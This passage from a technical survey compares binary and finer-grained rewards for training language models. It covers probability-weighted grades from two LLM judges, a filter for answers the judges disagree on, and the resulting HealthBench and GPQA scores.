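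Two experiments that changed little besides the reward found only small differences between binary and finer-grained rewards. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to use tools, rewarding either an exact match with the reference answer or the degree of word overlap. The average score on five benchmarks was 48.0 with exact match and 48.2 with overlap. Partial credit helped on factual questions but hurt on arithmetic and financial ones, where an answer with one wrong digit can overlap heavily with the right answer and still be useless. *R3S* (2026) rewarded a model for translating math problems so that they stayed solvable. Accuracy on a multilingual test was 47.4 percent with a binary reward and 46.8 percent with a three-level reward.

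### Rewards averaged over the judge's probabilities

Averaging a judge's possible grades, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, breaks many ties in evaluation and can also produce a finer reward for training. *Judging the Judges* used this method to train Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions, with DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges. Each judge's average grade on a five-point scale is weighted by 1/(1 + variance), so a judge counts for less when its probabilities are more spread out. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on 5 and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. Their averages are 5 and 3, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined grade is 4.33, compared with 4 if both judges had equal weight.

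The method also filters out answers the judges disagree on. If the judges' averages differ by more than 1.2 points, as they do here, the software replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so the answer's advantage becomes zero and it has no influence on training.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Best single judge, whole-number grades | 0.339 |
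| Two judges, probability averages | 0.330 |
| Two judges, whole-number grades, filter | 0.295 |
| Two judges, probability averages, filter | 0.364 |

Probability averages did slightly worse than the best single judge until the researchers added the filter. The averages then beat whole-number grades from the same two judges by 0.069, but the comparison also changed other things, since the whole-number grades normally used a ten-point scale and only the probability averages had confidence weights. The weights seem to matter a great deal. On a subset of HealthBench, replacing them with each judge's highest single probability lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, which was worse than no training, even though the reward still used probability averages.

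GPT-4o-mini also graded the final test, which could have favored models trained to get high grades from it, but a judge from another company ranked the same method first. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with known answers, the method scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant over five training runs.
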